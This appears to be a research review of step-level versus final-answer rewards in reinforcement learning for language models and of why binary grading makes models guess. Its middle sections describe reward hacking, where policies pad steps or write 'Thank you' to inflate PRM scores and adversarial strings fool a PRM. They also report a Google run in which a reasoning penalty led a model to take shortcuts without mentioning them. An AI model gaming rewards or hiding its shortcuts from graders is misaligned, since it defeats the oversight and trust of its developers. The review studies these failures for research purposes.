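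These experiments mostly measured final answers, so they can't show that the policies reasoned more soundly. Agrawal and colleagues did use a second PRM to score responses from two of their trained models. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.14 and those from the model trained on whole-response PRM scores averaged 0.03, although both models were right less than 2% of the time. This suggests that VeriGate's steps were better, but the second PRM was also imperfect and the comparison didn't include ordinary GRPO.

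### Beyond mathematics

A PRM trained on maths solutions may not recognize good steps in other kinds of reasoning. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned competitive programming problems into everyday word problems and trained Qwen3-8B on them with GRPO. They used the intermediate results of a program that solves the original problem as checkpoints, and rewarded the model for the share it matched. The table compares this reward with a final-answer check and two maths-trained PRMs.

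| Reward | General reasoning average (%) | Maths average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.2 | 66.7 |
| Final-answer check | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 61.4 | 67.4 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| Program checkpoints | 65.2 | 70.5 |

Both PRMs did worse than the final-answer check, even on the maths benchmarks, and the Math-Shepherd PRM left the model worse at maths than before training. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the PRMs had learned from step-by-step maths and couldn't reliably score the new kind of reasoning. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't measure the PRMs' accuracy on these solutions. The checkpoints beat the final-answer check by 1.4 points in general reasoning and 1.1 in maths. About 70% of the general-reasoning gain came from one of the six benchmarks, GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

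Step rewards can also help with logic problems. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied how much of the reward came from matching a reference trace and how much from the final answer. With a reward for the answer alone, reinforcement learning made models worse at abductive tasks, which involve inferring an explanation from observations. Giving the trace 20% of the weight was enough to prevent this.

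Free-form answers are harder to grade because a program can't simply compare them with a key. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) addresses reading comprehension and medical questions without training a PRM. The policy sees the correct answer and writes several chains of reasoning towards it, and P2S keeps as a reference the one that makes that answer most likely. It rewards a new response for each step that makes the rest of the reference reasoning more likely. Like VeriGate, P2S uses its step rewards only if all the sampled answers fail. Zhong and colleagues report that it beat strong baselines on both kinds of question. But the reference reasoning comes from the policy and may be unsound, so a high reward shows that a response agrees with that reasoning, not that it is correct.

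### Why the results differ

Question difficulty affects how much a final-answer reward can teach. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 66% chance of failing all of eight attempts. Agrawal and colleagues found that every answer sampled from their 1.5-billion-parameter model was wrong for 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. One pass of GRPO training reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. Step rewards have the most to add on problems where every sampled answer is wrong.

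PRMs are also less reliable on hard problems. The same study found that PRM scores separated right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on MATH-500, but much less well on OlympiadBench and DAPO-MATH, where many right solutions got low scores. Methods that used a PRM sparingly did better than those that used it for everything, perhaps because the PRM could only add noise on easier questions, which already had a reliable signal, while its poor signal still helped on harder questions that had no other.

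Model size seems to matter too, though no study here isolates its effect. Replacing the final-answer check with a PRM's score for the whole response reduced the smaller VeriGate model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 92.33% to 92.00%. Palandye and colleagues got their ten-point gain from process rewards with a model of half a billion parameters. The 2026 reinforcement learning experiments that reported model sizes used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how step rewards would affect the much larger models that leading laboratories train.

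The source of the step labels may matter more than whether training grades steps or answers. Used alone, process rewards did best when they came from worked solutions, and program checkpoints also beat a final-answer check. Both kinds of labels came from known intermediate results. Learned PRMs had to estimate whether each step was good, and used alone they usually did worse than the final-answer check. Worked solutions and programs are less widely usable because someone has to write them first.

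Differences in computation also complicate the comparison. Liu and colleagues report that VPPO takes about 1.1 times as long per training step as GRPO. This figure excludes the computation needed to train the PRM, and outcome-only training could use the extra time to generate more samples. P2S doesn't need a separate PRM, but it has to generate reference reasoning and compare each response with it at many points. A method that slightly outperforms GRPO after the same number of training steps might therefore not outperform it with the same amount of computation.

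### Checking the steps but giving one score

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof instead of a number, so there is no final answer to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had decided against using a PRM for its earlier R1 model, addressed this problem in late 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted obviously flawed proofs as valid.

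Their solution is a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a mostly sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0. They trained the verifier to match scores from mathematical experts, but it could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems it listed. So they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. After they added its judgment to the verifier's reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

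The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. If a response has the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. If the proof is worthless, claiming that it is perfect earns 0, but a well-founded admission that it fails earns 0.24. The reward therefore favours candour about a failed proof, while still paying much more for a good one.

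The grader reads the steps carefully but gives the proof one score. Shao and colleagues train with GRPO, so a sound line and a faulty line in the same proof receive the same advantage. This is an outcome-only signal by the definition used here, although it contains much more information about the reasoning than a final-answer check does. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses the term "process-aware" for a similar reward, in which a PRM examines each step but only its final yes-or-no verdict counts. Such a reward could distinguish trace A from trace B without assigning credit to their individual steps.

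DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs. For these results, the model generated 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't train the same model on final answers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the performance came from the new reward and how much from this search.

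Formal proofs allow a more precise reward because Lean, the proof checker, can identify the first command that fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with a separate one for each command, and treats everything from the first error onward as incorrect. This gives the policy step-level credit without a learned PRM, but only for proofs written in Lean.

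## What goes wrong when the steps are graded?

Reinforcement learning changes a policy in whatever way raises its reward. Reward hacking happens when a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well. A PRM gives the policy many scores to exploit, one for each step. DeepSeek cited the risk of reward hacking when it left PRMs out of R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

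### DeepSeek's reasons for not using a PRM

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among the approaches that failed early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons: a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining system.

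Researchers have partial answers to the first two problems. Liu and colleagues describe ASPRM, which uses a model's confidence to decide where each step ends. This divides responses consistently, but someone still has to decide whether each step is right. Monte Carlo labels avoid the cost of human labelers, but they mark some wrong steps as correct and some correct steps as wrong.

Reward hacking also happens with other reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* charts a training run with a helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, with rules that checked the answer and the format instead of a learned reward model. It later returned to learned graders for the proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2.

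### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Zheng and colleagues warn that models can earn step rewards by writing long steps with no real content. How easily they can do this depends on how the training method combines the step scores. The table gives made-up PRM scores for responses to the notebook problem, including trace A, which solves it correctly, and trace G, which subtracts correctly but divides wrongly.

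| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| A, plus five restatements of the question | 0.9, 0.9, then 0.95 five times | 6.55 | 0.9 |
| G | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| G, plus five restatements of the question | 0.9, 0.1, then 0.95 five times | 5.75 | 0.1 |
| One restatement and no solution | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding more than solving the problem, so the padded wrong solution scores much higher than the short correct one. Restating the question adds nothing if the solution's score is its lowest step score instead.

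Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested both rules in training. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to reward three Qwen2.5 models. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards. In one response, the model wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, several of which were wrong. Summing gave the planning steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative advantages. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving the problem.

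Their method, PURE, replaces the sum. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the credit for step t is

G(t) = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it, and steps after it get nothing. In practice, PURE approximates this rule by multiplying each step's score by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

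Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1 for training, which gives the wrong division in trace G more than 99.9% of the weight. In the response with three planning steps, the min-form rule gave all nine steps negative advantages, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed rewards collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When the minimum reward replaced the sum, training on PRM scores alone reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with a final-answer check, and matched the accuracy of answer-check training in about 30% as many steps. This result is an exception, since a learned PRM used alone usually does worse than an answer check. However, the 49.3% comes from the best checkpoint saved during training and doesn't reflect what happened later.

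### Why the minimum rewards saying little

In the last row of the table, a response that restates the question and stops has the highest minimum, 0.95. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a very short response is safest.

In Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only training, accuracy dropped sharply at about step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Their PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so "Thank you" can score well because it contains no error, even if no solution follows. Reward hacking eventually appeared in all their PRM-only runs.

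How a method calculates advantages can also favour responses with fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each earn 0.6 in total. A response with two steps gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while one with six steps gets 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. The policy learned to put everything into one enormous step, which left no separate steps to grade. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the average over tokens, using a fixed maximum length.

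In a harsher test, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems with PRM scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. These problems are very hard for such a small model, so the finding is that accuracy failed to rise with the reward, not that a capable model got worse. Two PRMs led to different failures:

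- **Skywork's PRM**, with the last step's score as the reward, led to elaborate but flawed reasoning.
- **Qwen's PRM**, with the minimum as the reward, led to very short text that avoided errors by avoiding substance.

Tiwari and colleagues also edited existing solutions to see which changes affected each PRM's score. When they paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's barely changed. When they inserted false assumptions, Qwen's score dropped sharply for many solutions but stayed high for many others. Rewording a solution usually changed either PRM's score by less than 0.1.

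They conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong, since Qwen's PRM caught many of the false assumptions and rewording barely changed either PRM's scores. Their results better support the narrower claim that each PRM misses certain kinds of error and that reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards those errors. Tests on fixed text can also miss a weakness. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the average score given by a small Skywork PRM from 0.24 to 0.95 but lowered the score given by Qwen's PRM, which still failed as a training reward.

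### What a final-answer check can and can't prevent

To fix this, Cheng and colleagues added an answer check for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used PRM scores for all 8,000. Training remained stable, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose to 53.3%, five points above training with the answer check alone. Almost all of that lead came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. The combination also beat the answer check alone on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

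VeriGate, the method from Agrawal and colleagues, restricts the PRM more tightly by using it only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. If one response in a group is right and another reads "Thank you", the answer check alone decides the rewards, and the "Thank you" response gets the lower one. A response that the PRM would overrate therefore can't receive a higher reward than a correct one from the same group.

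But when every answer is wrong, the PRM alone determines the reward, and VeriGate still adds all later scores to each step's score. Suppose a group has two wrong responses, one with two steps and one with six, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. The sums are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short response and fall from 3.0 to 0.5 for the long one. After VeriGate's normalization, the first step of the long response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the first step of the short one gets −0.58, although the PRM rated all the steps equally.

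Agrawal and colleagues prove that their method's advantages stay the same if these sums all shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor. This rules out some forms of reward hacking, but not padding. If a writing style adds 0.1 to every step's score, the first step of a six-step response gains 0.6 and the first step of a two-step response gains 0.2, so the shift isn't uniform and some incentive to pad remains. In their experiments, VeriGate still reduced reward hacking compared with training on a single PRM score for the whole response.

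Restricting the PRM also stops it from penalizing bad steps in traces that reach the right answer. In a group that contains trace B and some wrong answers, VeriGate works exactly like GRPO and rewards B's two bad steps.

The answer check can also miss bad writing. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards while keeping the answer check for some problems. At step 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in correct answers. Training collapsed within five steps. A filter that gave such responses no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the filter missed.

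Cheng and colleagues suggest another remedy, PRMs that write out their reasoning, since these might recognize an empty or repetitive response. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) notes that after such a PRM marks one step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect too. These PRMs also tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which convey little about how uncertain the judgment is.

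### When graded reasoning stops reporting what the model does

Grading can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that works only on the test cases.

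To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

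If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would then have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though the comparison covers only two runs.

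A model can learn not to mention its shortcuts without any intention to hide them. Suppose two responses take the same shortcut and only one mentions it. A grader that reads the reasoning is more likely to penalize the one that mentions it, so training makes such mentions less likely. A check of only the final answer gives both responses the same reward.

A PRM's correctness score creates some of the same pressure, because it also rewards or penalizes written reasoning. Trace E, for example, notes that the pen's price is missing and then assumes 2 euros. If a PRM penalizes the stated assumption but accepts a bare "11 − 2 = 9", training will favour the version that doesn't mention the missing price.

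But a correctness score usually penalizes a mistake in the work itself. If a model relies on its written arithmetic, it has to fix a wrong division to score better, and this also improves the answer. Deleting a remark about a shortcut, however, leaves the shortcut in place. Google's run used a penalty for shortcuts rather than a PRM, so it doesn't show how often training on correctness scores makes reasoning less candid.

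The risk depends more on what the grader reads than on where it places the reward. A single score for a whole response can have the same effect if the grader reads the reasoning first. Google responds by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Applied strictly, that policy would rule out using a PRM to penalize reasoning during training, but developers could still use the PRM to choose among finished solutions.

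### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even an accurate grader may not be checking what its developers think it is. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models that compare two responses and list their reasons before choosing one. They broke human experts' explanations into separate points and measured the share of those points that each model also made, which they call rationale consistency. Each of the model's reasons could match only one human point, so a vague remark couldn't count several times.

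In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the experts. The experts made four points, including that the other response never named the product and exceeded the limit. o3 made three of these points. o3-mini made none, and instead praised the winning response for its emojis and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters". Overall, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the experts', was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure.

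Wang and colleagues then trained graders with a reward that multiplies two scores. The first is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so a wrong verdict gets no reward, whatever the reasons. The second measures how many of the human points the grader made and how early it listed them. If there are four human points and a grader's first and third reasons match two of them, the second score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42.

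Training on verdicts alone had reduced rationale consistency, and the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. The resulting graders also chose the right response more often than graders trained on verdicts alone, by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another. This suggests supervising the reasons improves the verdicts too. But rationale consistency measures only whether a grader lists the same reasons as human experts. It doesn't measure whether those reasons determined the verdict, and it doesn't count valid points the experts missed.

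Graders may reach right answers through flawed reasoning more often than models that solve maths problems do. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the right response but gave a flawed critique, whereas they rarely reached a right answer on MATH-500 through invalid reasoning. A grader choosing between two responses can guess right half the time, but guessing rarely solves a maths problem because there are many possible wrong answers. Harder maths problems may be different, since many of the solutions that reach the right answer on ProcessBench's Olympiad-level problems contain faulty steps.

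A PRM that labels each step as correct or incorrect has only two choices, so it too can pick the right label without a good reason. For example, Fan and colleagues' TIPS judge sometimes located the first error in a solution but explained it wrongly. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier addresses this by checking the verifier's reasons, but most PRMs output only a number for each step, so there are no written reasons to check.

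## Why do right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess?

A final-answer check is harder to exploit than a PRM, but it usually gives no reward for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Guessing therefore earns more reward on average than abstaining, because some guesses are correct.

### The expected value of a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a short proposition. Take a question with a finite set R of plausible responses, and let A be the abstentions among them. A grader g is binary if it meets three conditions:

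- It gives every response a score of 0 or 1.
- It gives at least one response a 1.
- It gives every abstention a 0.

The model knows that the grader is binary but not which responses earn the 1. Whatever probabilities it assigns to the possibilities, an abstention never has the highest expected score:

A ∩ argmax E[g(r)] = ∅, with r ranging over R

Under binary grading, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If there are N possible responses and at least one is correct, the one most likely to be correct has at least a 1/N chance, so guessing it has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a date picked at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is still higher than an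 abstention's.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. The guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 on average, and abstaining earns 0. Now suppose the model takes a test with 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. If it guesses, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong, so it ranks higher by accuracy.

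Kalai and colleagues' proposition is about tests, but the usual RLVR reward meets the same conditions. Suppose a policy abstains on a question half the time and otherwise guesses with a 10% chance of success. In large GRPO groups, the rewards have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.218. Each abstention and each wrong guess gets an advantage of −0.05 / 0.218 = −0.23. Each right guess gets 4.36, so the average for guesses is +0.23. Training therefore shifts probability from abstaining to guessing, although nine in ten guesses are wrong. In small groups this happens only some of the time. If four of eight responses are guesses, all four fail in 66% of groups, and those groups add nothing to the update.

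The argument applies to questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, not to unanswerable ones. If the answer key for an unanswerable question is "cannot be determined", abstaining earns a reward of 1, so the third condition fails. If the question has no accepted answer, every response gets 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from it. So unless the key is faulty, right-or-wrong grading never directly rewards a model for making up a missing detail. If training makes such answers more common, the model has probably learned from ordinary questions to always answer, and does the same on unanswerable ones.

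### Where the guesses come from

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce guesses that the model already makes. The other half of Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why a model makes them after pretraining, the initial training on raw text. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from false ones, in a test set that contains equal shares of each. Their bound is

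error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model misclassifies 10% of statements and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it writes will be false.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes examples of "I don't know".

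The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, so later training could in principle remove the guesses. Whether it does depends on what it rewards.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers also choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks use the same scoring. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes the pressure from benchmarks from the training reward. The reward changes a model's parameters, while a benchmark affects which finished model a company releases. The two coincide when developers train on a benchmark's own questions, as they often do with GSM8K.

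*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, adds an experiment with four leading models from late 2025. The researchers asked each model the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the share of questions each model got right and wrong. The wrong shares come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a point.

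| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Right with the check (%) | Wrong with the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer that cared only about accuracy would leave it out. Before the check, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third. The researchers used default settings and warn that this isn't a controlled comparison between models.

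In another part of the experiment, the prompt stated how much credit abstaining would earn. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. An earlier test that Ravikumar cites had similar results on a different set of factual questions. It subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and only 3 of 36 models scored above zero.

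These results show that current models guess more than the stated scoring rules justify, but not that outcome rewards caused the guessing, because the developers trained each model with several methods.

### One model at each stage of training

To see what each kind of training does, Kirichenko and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on versions of Tulu 3 that its developers had saved during training. Tulu 3 started as Llama 3.1 8B and was trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated example responses, then DPO, then RLVR. The main measure was abstention recall, which is how often the model abstained on questions that called for it.

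Recall tended to rise during supervised fine-tuning and DPO in most of the benchmark's six scenarios, which include questions that no one can answer and questions with a false premise. It then fell during RLVR, when the model trained on maths and instruction-following tasks that a program could check. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with this. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that optimizing for a clear-cut reward affects how the model handles uncertain questions.

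This is some of the best evidence that a right-or-wrong reward reduces abstention, because the versions before and after RLVR differ only in that stage. But it covers one training recipe, with the stages in one order. The grading is also imperfect, since another language model decided which responses were abstentions, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The exception to the early rise was underspecified context, the scenario that includes problems like the notebook question without the pen's price. Recall there ended lower than before any of this training. It fell most sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had received any right-or-wrong reward, so RLVR can't be the main cause. Kirichenko and colleagues think the example responses may have included too few questions with missing details. A model trained to imitate only complete answers sees no examples of abstaining.

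### Refusal rates after outcome training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used PPO to train four models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal, even though the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

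Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in a set called UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. The table gives the refusal rates after training.

| Unanswerable questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
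| UMWP: maths word problems | 1% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| SUM: altered competition problems | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| SelfAware: factual questions | 1% | 9% | 16% | 1% |

Song and colleagues report that training cut some refusal rates by more than 80%. The absolute falls were smaller because the rates were low to begin with, averaging between 0 and 20% for each model across the three sets. The scoring counted a refusal only if the box for the final answer contained the exact words "I don't know". A response that explained which fact was missing but left out the phrase would count as a failure, so some of the fall could reflect a change in wording.

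The training problems were ordinary maths problems with known answers, which a model is right to attempt. The harm came when the models treated other questions the same way. Most of them stopped declining questions in SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located, even though these have little in common with competition maths. When Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones that rewarded "I don't know", refusals rose sharply in three of the four models. The cause was therefore what the reward credited, not reinforcement learning itself.

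A similar carry-over appears in models that use tools. Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026), who gave models tasks without the tool they needed. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which involves no tools, made the models more likely to call a tool that didn't exist. But so did turning on step-by-step reasoning through the prompt, without any new training. Some of the effect may come from reasoning at length and not from the reward.

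### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B and the other, s1.1, was a version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training had made them more accurate.

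This evidence about rewards is limited because neither reasoning model learned directly from right-or-wrong rewards. Their developers trained both to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which had learned largely from such rewards. The two models could have picked up R1's habit of always answering, or the imitation training could have weakened what they had learned earlier about abstaining.

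Longer reasoning didn't fix models' failure to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at various lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention recall stayed flat on unanswerable versions of GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. The distilled Llama model followed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

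The reasoning often contained doubt that the answer left out, as in trace E. The grader found more expressions of uncertainty when it could read the trace as well as the answer. A reward based only on the final answer gives a model no reason to act on that doubt, because declining to answer earns no reward.

However, doubt in a trace isn't a reliable sign that the model should have abstained. Counting it as abstention also lowered precision, because the traces expressed doubt about answerable questions too. The problem was worst for s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work at length.

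In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu and colleagues looked for signs that a model had recognized the flaw in a question before answering it anyway. They interrupted failed traces and asked the model why the question was unanswerable, and it often explained correctly. But that prompt reveals that the question is flawed, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the flaw when asked but doesn't show that it had already noticed it.

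A second test avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using only the model's internal activations. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and mostly passed 80% by the end. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning, the models also gave "I don't know" a lower probability in traces that later failed than in traces that ended in a correct abstention. So information about whether the question was answerable was often present but had too little influence on the answer.

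Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap in ten open models, including two from the recent Qwen 3.5 series. They measured how far each model leaned towards answering or abstaining before it wrote anything, by comparing the scores of the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

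Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to typically about 5% of a model's components. Those in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. The study doesn't compare models trained on different rewards, so it describes how a model comes to guess but not which stage of training is responsible.

### Preferences can push either way

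Human preferences don't give abstention a fixed value, so they can teach a model either to guess or to abstain. Suppose raters always prefer a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, the abstention wins 90% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones will then score the abstention log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 points higher. With these raters, abstaining scores higher whenever a guess is less than 50% likely to be right.

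That calculation assumes raters can tell when an answer is wrong. If they can't, and they pick the more definite response 70% of the time, the guess scores log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 points higher, however often it is wrong.

Developers lose this flexibility if they build preference pairs with a final-answer check. An abstention and a wrong answer both fail the check, so they never form a pair. An abstention can appear only as the rejected response, paired with a right answer, and each such pair trains the model against abstaining.

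Real preference data have sometimes encouraged caution. Tulu 3's abstention recall kept rising in most scenarios during DPO, and InstructGPT, whose labelers were told to reward humility, hedged too much. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, DPO reduced calls to missing tools but also made the models less useful, so preference training can make models too cautious.

Other evidence suggests that training after pretraining can make a model overconfident. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The charts don't show how much of that change came from human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025)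 lists overconfidence from RLHF as a consequence of binary grading, but this is part of a classification of causes, not a measured result. Binary grading is also an odd fit for ordinary RLHF, in which raters compare responses and don't have to mark them right or wrong.

Language model graders can penalize abstention just by following their instructions. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks whose grading isn't binary, has a language model score responses from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues note that under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" response that contains made-up claims.

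The results from Tulu 3, InstructGPT and GPT-4 show that preference training can move a model in either direction, but not how strong any bias towards confident wording is. They all come from finished training runs, where the effect of any such bias is mixed with the effects of everything else raters responded to. A more direct test would show raters or reward models pairs of responses that make the same claims with different degrees of confidence.

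### Reasoning models that abstain more

Several results don't fit the idea that outcome-trained reasoning models always guess. SimpleQA's original results from 2024, which Ravikumar tabulates, include two of OpenAI's early reasoning models and two of its ordinary ones:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Not attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
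| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 |
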